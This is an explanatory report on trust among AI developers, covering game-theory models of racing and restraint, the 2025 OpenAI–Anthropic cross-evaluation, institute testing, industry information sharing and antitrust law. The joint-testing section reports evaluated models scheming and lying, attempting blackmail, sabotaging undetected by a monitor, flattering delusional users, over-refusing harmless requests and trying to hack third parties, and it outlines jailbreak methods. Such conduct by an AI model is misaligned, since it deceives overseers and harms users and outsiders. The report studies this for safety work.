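If nobody checks, betrayal earns almost twice as much as cooperation. A check every four rounds on average ends the exploitation early enough to make betrayal a poor strategy, and reduces the payoff of each member of an honest pair by only about 3 units. At one check in 25 rounds, betrayal earns nearly as much as cooperation.

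The victim still ends with a loss of 12.5 units at the 25 per cent rate, mostly because it keeps checking a partner that never cooperates again, and each check lowers its payoff. It would do better to stop dealing with that partner, but the model does not allow this. The model also makes betrayal easier than it might be in practice, because the defector knows exactly when its partner will relax. Han, Perret and Powers recommend that trusting players keep this secret.

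Adding the two trust-based strategies to a population raises cooperation in most of the cases examined, especially when each check reduces a player's payoff by a moderate or large amount. Tit for tat does poorly in those cases because it checks every round. Trust lowers cooperation when checks reduce payoffs only slightly but trusting players rarely make them, because defectors do well against players who seldom check.

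Defectors also prevail when the stakes are very high and the relationship is short. With payoffs 1,000 times as large and an average of 20 rounds, trust-based defectors are by far the most common players. A race for advanced AI might have both features. But this result holds the checking rate at 25 per cent, and a developer with that much at stake would have good reason to check every time. Cooperation rates can also mislead here, because they rise even when hardly any trusting cooperators remain. This happens because trust-based defectors cooperate for three rounds before they defect, while ordinary defectors never cooperate.

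*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to other games. In assurance games without mistakes, checking less often hardly changes how much players cooperate. Reciprocity helps to get cooperation started, after which players who always cooperate without checking can take over. But if players sometimes defect by accident, less checking raises cooperation in assurance games too, because a player who doesn't notice an accidental defection doesn't start a cycle of retaliation.

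How far to relax checking depends on the game. When Perret and colleagues cut the checking rate from 25 to 4 per cent, cooperation rose in assurance games but fell in prisoner's dilemmas. Two developers that gain nothing by cheating each other can therefore check less often than two that are tempted to cheat. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that the players in their model can never regain lost trust and cannot adjust how often they check. They also cite an experiment in which people paid to learn what a partner had done. Participants checked less often when checking cost more and as the rounds went on, much as the trusting strategy does.

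### A simulation with the conclusion built in

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) simulates reciprocity under "coopetition", where parties cooperate and compete at the same time, as Apple does with the developers who sell through its App Store. Each party responds to whether its partner has recently been more or less cooperative than usual. Pant and Yu multiply the strength of this response by the party's current level of trust. As a result, they write, "low trust dampens reciprocity even when conditional cooperation would be strategically rational".

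The model assumes a link between trust and reciprocity by multiplying one by the other. If everything else is equal, the same friendly act brings a response three times as strong at a trust of 0.9 as at 0.3. Pant and Yu ran the simulation with 15,625 combinations of settings and found the expected link in every one, but the multiplication almost guarantees that result, so it is not evidence about how people or firms behave.

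Trust in the simulation also falls about three times as fast after a breach as it rises after cooperation, a ratio that Pant and Yu take from behavioural economics. They compared the model with the App Store's history from 2008 to 2024 and gave it 43 out of 51 points for reproducing documented patterns. This score makes the model somewhat plausible as a description of one commercial relationship, but it does not show that low initial trust made Apple or the developers cooperate less than was in their interest.

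### When one firm's restraint slows the others

In the race with pledges, a developer that is safe alone gets almost nothing. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about restraint by a single firm in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, but leaves less for preventing a catastrophe that would hit every firm, whoever caused it. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, the model implies that rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously.

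A simpler model, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100. One spends a fraction x of its resources on speed and the other a fraction y, and the first firm wins with probability x / (x + y). The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe equals the fraction it spent on speed. A firm that loses the race gets nothing, and neither firm gets anything after a catastrophe. The first firm's expected payoff is therefore 100 × (1 − x) × x / (x + y), and its best reply is x = √(y² + y) − y. If the second firm commits to a value of y in advance, the results are:

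| Committed firm's spending on speed (y) | Rival's best reply (x) | Committed firm's payoff | Rival's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (no special restraint) | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 28% | 32% | 33.7 | 36.3 | 30% |
| 20% | 29% | 32.7 | 42.0 | 25% |

The rival slows down because it is already more likely to win. Extra speed adds less to its chances and endangers a prize the rival will probably get. A modest commitment leaves both firms better off, though the rival gains most of the benefit. A larger commitment makes the race safer still, but leaves the committing firm slightly worse off than if it had made no commitment.

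The Chicago model differs from the race with pledges mainly in how it rewards speed. In the race with pledges, developers are either safe or unsafe and the faster one is certain to win, so a small advantage decides the race. In the Chicago model, speed only improves a firm's chances, and a slower firm can still come first. If one firm slows down, its rival doesn't have to promise anything, because slowing down is in the rival's own interest. The rival needs to believe that the first firm really will go slower, but the first firm doesn't have to trust the rival to reciprocate.

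This makes credibility the main difficulty. A firm that announces restraint but secretly speeds up would gain from its rival's caution, so a rival that suspects this has no reason to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that ways of making commitments binding can help, but only in some circumstances. They also favour a cautious public AI project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

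As more firms enter the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway. Giving each firm more resources lowers the danger if there are few firms, but raises it once there are too many.

Restraint is harder to start in some models with a shared catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may both race or both hold back at middling levels of risk. They find that faster progress in safety research favours holding back. But if the danger rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop capability.

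*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: firms value the present more than the future, they would not bear all the harm from a disaster, and they compete for a prize. A reciprocal commitment mainly reduces the competition for the prize, so two firms that trusted each other completely could still agree on a pace that was too fast for everyone else.

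## Joint testing: OpenAI and Anthropic examine each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which took place in June and early July. OpenAI's report (2025) calls the exercise the first of its kind. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the scores are now useful mainly as a record of what two rivals were willing to reveal about each other.

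### What each company allowed

Each company tested the other's models through its public API (application programming interface), which lets programmers send requests to a model from their own software. Any paying customer could have run many of the same tests. As a special concession, each company relaxed some of the filters around its models. These filters block dangerous requests and answers separately from what the model learned in training, so leaving them all on would have hidden how the model itself behaves.

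| | OpenAI tests Anthropic | Anthropic tests OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Access | Public API, some filters relaxed | Public API, some filters relaxed |
| Behaviours tested | Following the right instructions, resisting manipulation, inventing facts, scheming | Helping with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage |
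| Model's private reasoning | OpenAI published extracts | Anthropic could not use tests that required it |

The last row shows that the exchange was slightly uneven. Reasoning models, such as o3, work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning at length, while Anthropic had to judge OpenAI's models by their answers and actions. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because it was incompatible with the API version that Anthropic's tools best supported.

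The companies showed each other their results before publication. Bowman and colleagues say the companies did this to reduce the chance of a major misunderstanding about how either had used the other's models.

### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI first tested how the models handled conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on a model usually gives it hidden instructions, which should take priority over what a user asks. In one test, the hidden instructions contained a password and a simulated user tried to extract it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got perfect scores. In longer conversations where the user kept pushing the model to break its instructions, the two Claude models did slightly better than o3, the best of OpenAI's models.

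Claude did less well against *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help. OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read through the failures and attributed most of the gap to mistakes by the automatic grader. One real weakness was that Claude sometimes answered a harmful question if the user asked how people had done the thing in the past.

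In another test, the model played a maths tutor who was not allowed to give away the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on, which OpenAI called surprising.

The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often, and gave both more correct answers and more invented ones. When asked about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models. OpenAI had switched off web browsing to make the questions hard, and all the models do extremely well on them when they can browse.

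The last group of tests measured *scheming*, which here meant breaking a rule and then lying about it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had designed 13 scenarios. In one, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool in order to get access to it, and then found that using it would give a much better result. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without, and the two companies' models schemed almost equally often overall.

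### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied mostly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that generated unusual situations and played them out with the model under test. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, and researchers read some of them. The misuse scores came from roughly 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned (badly at odds with what its makers intended), though every model did something concerning in simulation. On most tests, o3 did about as well as Anthropic's best public models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. When hidden instructions encouraged cooperation, they gave detailed advice on making bombs and planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple request.

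Every model except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and praise. In the worst cases, a model first suggested that an apparently delusional user seek help, then began encouraging the delusion a few turns later. This was most common in GPT-4.1 and in Anthropic's own Opus 4. However, o3 was the most likely to refuse a harmless request, doing so in about 4 per cent of the auditor's extreme scenarios, compared with under 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

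Some of the most striking figures are hard to interpret. In a fictional scenario that gave the model a motive for blackmail, o3 attempted it in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent, but Anthropic had to change the scenario for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with the others. In a test of hidden sabotage, the Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at completing a harmful side task undetected by a monitoring model. Most of the difference probably arose because Anthropic's software discarded the OpenAI models' hidden reasoning between turns, which made them less capable.

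Even o3's good record on misuse depended on the test. When Anthropic used a second automated auditor, which ran 50 investigations of each model, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

### How far to trust a rival's test results

Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models. For example, people attacking particular OpenAI models had produced the conversations about conflicting instructions, which OpenAI then replayed to Claude. An attack designed for one model may miss the weak points of another, so these tests could have made Claude look better than it was.

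Anthropic's main auditing software was built for Claude and required models to use tools in a format unfamiliar to OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 per cent of conversations, which Anthropic blamed on its own set-up. Claude was also judging a competitor's models, although it usually did not know which model it was scoring.

The results are more useful as evidence of how the companies treated each other. OpenAI reported that Claude handled conflicting instructions better than its own models. Anthropic reported that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than its own models. A company trying to use the exercise to damage its rival would have had little reason to publish either finding. Publishing them is only modest evidence of good faith, because each company chose which of its tests to run and outsiders cannot tell what other tests would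 have shown.

### Why the exchange needed little trust

Neither company risked much. The models were already on sale, so a rival could study them anyway, and API access did not reveal how they were trained or let anyone copy them. By the time the results appeared, both companies could also answer criticism by pointing to improvements in a newer model. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, notes that the tests came before OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in early August.

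OpenAI and Anthropic published their reports on the same day, so neither had to go first and hope the other would follow. They also exchanged results beforehand. If one company had prepared an unfairly hostile report, the other would probably have found out in time to object or change its own plans.

In the original test-sharing example, a developer that cooperated alone lost 2 points, and the trust threshold was two thirds. If testing only released models reduces that loss to 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or about 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two companies that distrust each other could still agree to such an exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic's agreement is therefore weak evidence that they trust each other.

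Each company still had ways to exploit the exchange. Thousands of test conversations with some filters off could show it where a competitor's model was weak, which might help it improve or sell its own. It could publish the embarrassing results and leave out the flattering ones. It could also run easy or outdated tests on the rival's models while the rival tested its models as well as it could. This would be especially hard to prove, since finding few faults could mean either careless testing or a good model.

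The benefits were also modest. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests had put its models in situations it would not have thought to try, and had confirmed some of its own findings. Anthropic learned about limitations in its models and improved its testing tools.

Exchanging unreleased models would probably be more useful, because developers could fix faults before release. But it would also reveal to each developer what its competitor was about to release and how good it was. If each valued that knowledge more than the other's continued cooperation, the exchange would become a prisoner's dilemma. The 2025 exercise avoided this problem by using only released models.

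### The dispute over access to Claude

Between the tests and their publication, the companies clashed over OpenAI's use of Claude outside the tests. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API became public on 1 August. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. It called this a "direct violation" of its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model.

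OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard industry practice, used to measure progress and improve safety. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model*, OpenAI said it respected Anthropic's decision but found it disappointing, since its own API was still open to Anthropic.

Much of what outsiders know about the disputed use comes from a WIRED report, which The Decoder summarises in *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. According to the report, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm and defamation.

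This could have been safety testing, commercial research, or both. When a company sends a rival's model a thousand difficult prompts to learn how safe it is or how to beat it, the rival sees only the prompts, so the purpose is hard to tell. Unlike players in the repeated games with errors, the two sides also disagreed about whether the conduct broke the rules.

In June, Anthropic had already withdrawn most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, cited limited computing capacity but added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Commercial rivalry was therefore limiting access to Claude while the two companies were testing each other's models.

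Anthropic said it would continue to provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Crouse reports that Anthropic would allow OpenAI this access, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. Without a clear answer, OpenAI could not be sure it could test future versions of Claude on the same terms.

The dispute did not stop the joint exercise. Both companies published their reports less than four weeks later and thanked each other, and OpenAI had not cut off Anthropic in return. A strict grim-trigger player would have ended all cooperation after the first apparent breach, but these companies seem to have kept their safety work separate from their commercial quarrel. However, the tests were finished by early July, so publishing the results required little further cooperation. It is less clear whether the two would have started a new round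 of tests in August.

### Whether the exercise became a habit

Bowman and colleagues were glad to have taken part in the joint testing, but they expected closely coordinated efforts to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because such efforts take a lot of organising and require testers to work with unfamiliar models. They thought it would be easier to expand testing by publishing the test materials for anyone to use.

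Open materials also require less trust. A developer can run a published test on its own models without giving a rival access, and smaller companies not invited into a joint exercise can use it too. But a developer can train its model to pass a published test, or run the test privately and announce only a good result. Both are harder to do when a rival runs its own unpublished tests.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI and Anthropic had at times tested each other's models before release. In the 2025 exercise, however, both companies tested public models. Fortune may have been referring to later work or may have described the 2025 exercise inaccurately. One sentence in a news article is too little to establish that the companies had gone on to share unreleased models. The same article reported that relations between the two chief executives were poor enough that they had refused to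 hold hands for a group photo at a summit.

### Testing through a government institute

A developer can also have its models tested by an institute that does not compete with it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. That institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart is now the UK AI Security Institute.

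OpenAI gave the British institute much more access than it gave Anthropic during the same months. OpenAI says this work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's experts searched OpenAI's protections against biological misuse for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. They attacked prototype systems using knowledge of their design. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week.

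Anthropic, meanwhile, was testing OpenAI models that anyone could pay to use. The contrast suggests that OpenAI was willing to reveal far more to a tester with no competing product. Such a tester has little to gain by using what it learns against the developer. The developer still has to trust the tester to keep secrets and work competently, but does not have to guess whether a rival will reciprocate.

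NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in September that both companies had described concrete security improvements resulting from tests that CAISI ran with the UK institute. The companies' tests of each other's models, by comparison, came too late to change the models before their release.

Institute testing can support a reciprocal commitment if each developer submits to it on the understanding that its rivals do too. It can reassure a rival only if the rival knows that the tests took place, that they were equally demanding for everyone and that the developer acted on the results. Confidentiality makes a developer more willing to open its systems, but it also makes it harder for a rival to check these three points. Because the agreements are voluntary, each company may also worry that another will withdraw when testing threatens to delay a launch.

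Tests can be dangerous even when a neutral party runs them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties during testing in Britain. Similar incidents occurred in other tests, including one involving OpenAI and the security-testing company Irregular. A source told Axios that the test environment in these incidents had internet access to give evaluators a realistic picture of the models' abilities. The companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run.

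Relaxing safeguards was a fairly harmless concession in 2025, when most tests were simulated conversations. Relaxing them for models that can attack real computer systems can harm people who never agreed to the test. To repeat the exercise with such models, rivals would have to agree on how to contain them as well as what to publish, and trust each other's precautions.

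## Sharing safety information without helping a competitor

A developer that finds a fault other companies' models probably share can warn those companies without testing their models. The warning may prevent harm, but it may also reveal to a competitor where the developer is weak or how far ahead the developer is.

### A promise to join a forum

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments with the White House. The second was to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

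The details, which OpenAI published, require less than the heading suggests. The companies commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards, and the forum "can" help them share information about new capabilities and threats. On a literal reading, a company could keep most of this promise by joining a forum, without warning its rivals of anything.

A year after promising to self-regulate, the companies could point mainly to organizations they had joined. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reported that four of them had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, and that Amazon and Meta had since joined it. All seven belonged to a government consortium on AI safety, and several cited research with academics. None of the examples was a warning from one company to another.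 The magazine concluded that "More work is needed" because it could not tell how much of the activity was for show.

Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the companies' replies, doubted that working through the Forum, a nonprofit the companies funded themselves, was in the spirit of the promise. But he thought the Forum might let them share safety information that competitors would normally keep to themselves.

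### What the Forum's members agreed

In March 2025, all the Forum's members signed an agreement to do that. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information. The last column of this table adds what each might reveal to a competitor:

| Kind of information | Examples | What it might also reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, tampered training data | Weak points in the sender's model and safeguards |
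| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods and technical traces | Little about the model, perhaps something about customers |
| Capabilities of concern | Ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | How advanced the sender's models are |

Only member firms may take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the Forum, lists nine purposes for which they may use what they receive, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and creating artificial training data to fix known safety gaps. The exchange is confidential, and the Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

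The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum describes it as enabling members to share information rather than requiring them to. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May, the Forum added that these exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". That is more than the companies could show in 2024, but it is the Forum's own account of its members, and it leaves out how many reports they exchanged, who sent them and what any company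 changed as a result.

### One jailbreak and six companies

Suppose a member discovers a way of phrasing requests that gets its newest model to help with biological weapons, which the model normally refuses to do. The same phrasing may well work on other companies' models. The member sends the other five members the prompt, some of its model's answers and the fix it is working on.

The recipients can block the trick before anybody uses it against them, which makes the public safer. The sender benefits too, because if somebody used a rival's model to cause a disaster, new laws and frightened customers would probably affect every developer. A rival may also share safety information in return.

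Until the fix is ready, however, five competitors know how to break the sender's newest model. One of them could hint at the weakness to a customer. If the report leaks, the people it was meant to stop will have the method. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part could require them to report to regulators. Recipients also take on some risk, because a company that ignores a warning can't later claim it didn't know.

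The model's answers are the most revealing part of the report because they show how much biological knowledge the model contains. The sender could leave them out and let recipients try the prompt on their own models. It could also finish fixing its own model before sending the report, though this would leave the other companies' users exposed for longer. As in the original test-sharing example, leaving out sensitive details lowers the trust threshold.

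Some safety warnings can't be separated from information that helps competitors. If a developer warns its rivals that its model can now break into well-defended computer systems unaided, it also tells them that this is possible and that it got there first. Safety methods can also have commercial value. A training technique that makes a model follow safety rules more reliably might also make it follow customers' instructions more reliably. The Forum's limits on use forbid using the technique for that commercial purpose, but researchers can't forget it once they have learned it.

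### Taking reports and giving none

A company may prefer to receive warnings and send none. Suppose a group has six members, and each report is worth 2 points to each of the other five, while its sender loses 3 points through the work and the exposure. If every member sends one report, each gains 10 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. A member that sends nothing while the others share gains 10. If every member reasons this way, nobody shares and everybody gets 0. The Brown University students faced the same temptation with their common fund.

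The temptation disappears if the sender gains enough from its own report. Suppose warning the others reduces the risk of an industry-wide scandal, and that reduction is worth 4 points to the sender. The sender then gains by sharing, regardless of what the others do. Companies are therefore likely to be more willing to share warnings about misuse that would discredit them all than warnings that would mainly spare a rival embarrassment.

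Free riding is also hard to prove. A member that sends no reports may have found nothing, or may not have looked hard. The Forum could restrict access to members that contribute, but members might then send trivial reports to qualify. The Forum already warns against burying recipients in "low-value noise". Cutting off a free rider would also leave its users unprotected.

### When knowing a rival's position makes a race more dangerous

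Developers also learn who is ahead from reports about dangerous capabilities. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on the risk of disaster. Competitors have less reason to cut corners on safety when they learn they are far apart, and more reason when they learn they are close.

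A simple example, with invented numbers and a much simpler structure than their model, shows when each effect matters. A developer is racing a careful rival for a prize worth 100. Cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 95 to 100 per cent if the rival is far behind, and from 50 to 80 per cent if the two are level. If the rival is far ahead, the chance is 5 per cent either way. But cutting corners also brings a risk of disaster, which would destroy the prize. The developer's expected payoffs are:

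| Rival's position | Taking care | Cutting corners, 30% risk of disaster | Cutting corners, 10% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 95 | 70 | 90 |
| Level | 50 | 56 | 72 |
| Far ahead | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Unknown, each equally likely | 50 | 43.2 | 55.5 |

At a 30 per cent risk, a developer that does not know its rival's position takes care. If it learns that the two are level, it cuts corners, so the information makes the race more dangerous. At a 10 per cent risk, the uninformed developer cuts corners. If it learns that its rival is far behind or far ahead, it takes care, so here the information makes the race safer.

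Knowledge is therefore harmful in this example when uncertainty would have kept the developer careful and the race turns out to be close. The race may be close among the leading AI developers, who often release comparable models within months of each other. A developer can reduce this danger by describing a threat without saying how well its own model performs.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, keeping progress secret made it more profitable to cheat on joint restraint. Companies that have promised to slow down need to know whether their rivals are slowing down too, even if the same knowledge would be dangerous among companies that have made no such promise.

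### Which exchanges and slowdowns could be unlawful

Even companies that want to share information may hold back for legal reasons. This could happen with information about *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale and gaining access by deception. To detect this, the American companies could compare suspicious accounts, network addresses and coded fingerprints of prompts, which would reveal little about their own models.

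Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, he added that they had not discussed how to counter it. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing detection methods through the Forum. Both accounts can be true if the companies have limited their cooperation to detection.

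Antitrust law, mainly section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. They treat some, such as price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that courts accept no justification for them. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

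Applied to AI developers, the law treats different kinds of cooperation very differently:

- **Warnings about jailbreaks or attackers** are probably lawful in many cases, but lawyers may need time to check each one.
- **Exchanges of prices or costs** are risky, even if the companies discuss them at a safety meeting. Launch plans could cause similar trouble.
- **A joint decision to release a model only to trusted customers**, or to give the government longer to test it, could count as a limit on output.
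- **An agreement to slow down the development of capabilities** is the most exposed, because a court could treat it as illegal per se.

The wording and structure of a commitment affect its legal risk. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second looks much better to a court. The first is reciprocal because each company understands that the others will also slow down, but that understanding also makes it look like an unlawful agreement. A company that delays a model entirely on its own does not have this problem.

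AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported in September that a lawsuit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, but it shows that private customers can sue even if the government does not object.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to a Wired report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*. A few days later, Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. His statement is compatible with OpenAI's earlier question if he meant safety work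 that leaves each company free to set its own pace.

### What the Banks and Schiff bill would allow

A bill already before Congress would settle part of OpenAI's question. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July, and members of both parties introduced it in the House. It would create two exemptions from antitrust law:

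| | Exchanging information or help | Jointly delaying or limiting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Dealing with a covered security risk | Reducing a covered security risk |
| Advance notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required, stating the risk and the proposed limits |
| Explicit bar on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Who must prove good faith and a proper purpose | The companies | The companies |

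The covered risks are theft or dangerous use of AI by certain foreign countries, including China; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system; self-improvement that could lead to any of these; and vulnerability to certain kinds of unauthorised access. Companies could jointly delay training as well as release. They would have to give notice before starting a delay, but would not have to wait for approval.

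The bill requires safety to be the exclusive purpose of an arrangement, and defines "exclusive" as leaving no more than an "insubstantial part" for other aims. Companies that receive information need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the arrangement seemed likely to increase the covered risks overall.

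The bill would remove a legal obstacle to sharing, but it would not require anyone to share. A member of the Forum could still receive reports without contributing any, and a company that broke a promise to delay would face no penalty under the bill.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that the Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee in July. Supporters also tried a faster route through the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In September, Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in that bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill's contents on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A new Congress takes over in January, and any bill that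 has not passed by then has to start again.

### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought the companies were asking for barriers against challengers, and told reporters it sounded like "moat digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, has argued that the leading developers' calls for safety look like a disguised anti-competitive scheme.

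An exemption could help the leaders by letting them all hold back their best models, so that they spend less on outdoing each other while customers wait longer for improvements. They could also share safety warnings only among themselves, leaving newcomers with faults that the leaders had already fixed. But if only the leaders delayed, challengers would have time to catch up, so the leaders have a reason to seek rules that bind everyone. Challengers may find those rules harder to afford than the leaders do.

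The reply in Just Security is that the bill's safeguards make abuse very unlikely, and that smaller companies need the exemption most. They have fewer lawyers to check what they may share, and no startup belongs to the Forum. The exemption would apply to two or more private organisations of any size. The writers have an interest in the bill because their institute advised its sponsors on it. Google, one of the leaders the bill would help, has also endorsed it, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

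This reply works well for warnings about threats. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak does not raise anyone's prices. The bill would also let a startup receive the same warning, although nobody would be required to send it.

It works less well for joint delays, because any delay among leading companies also reduces competition between them. A court would have to decide whether commercial motives played more than an insubstantial part, and the companies would hold most of the evidence. An earlier version of the July bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required notice to the FTC as well as the Justice Department and let the FTC seek a court order. The July bill leaves both the notices and the power to seek an order to the Justice Department alone, and it keeps the notices secret. A customer or small rival harmed by a delay might therefore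 never learn that the companies had agreed to it. Publishing the notices, with dangerous technical details removed, would solve much of this problem.

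## Company policies that depend on what rivals do

A company that slows down entirely on its own faces less antitrust risk, but it has no agreement to stop a rival from taking advantage. Some developers have addressed this by making their own safety policies depend on what rivals do. Small differences in wording affect how much trust such a promise needs and who can exploit it.

### Three kinds of promise

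Suppose a developer promises to hold back any model that fails its safety tests. It can make the promise unconditional, or let it depend on its rivals in one of two ways:

| Promise | If the rival cuts corners | If both developers distrust each other |
|---|---|---|
| Starts when rivals join | The developer owes nothing, so the rival cannot exploit it | Each waits for the other, and neither promise starts |
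| Lapses when rivals defect | The rival can exploit the developer until the developer finds out | Both promises start, but suspicion or a mistake can end them |
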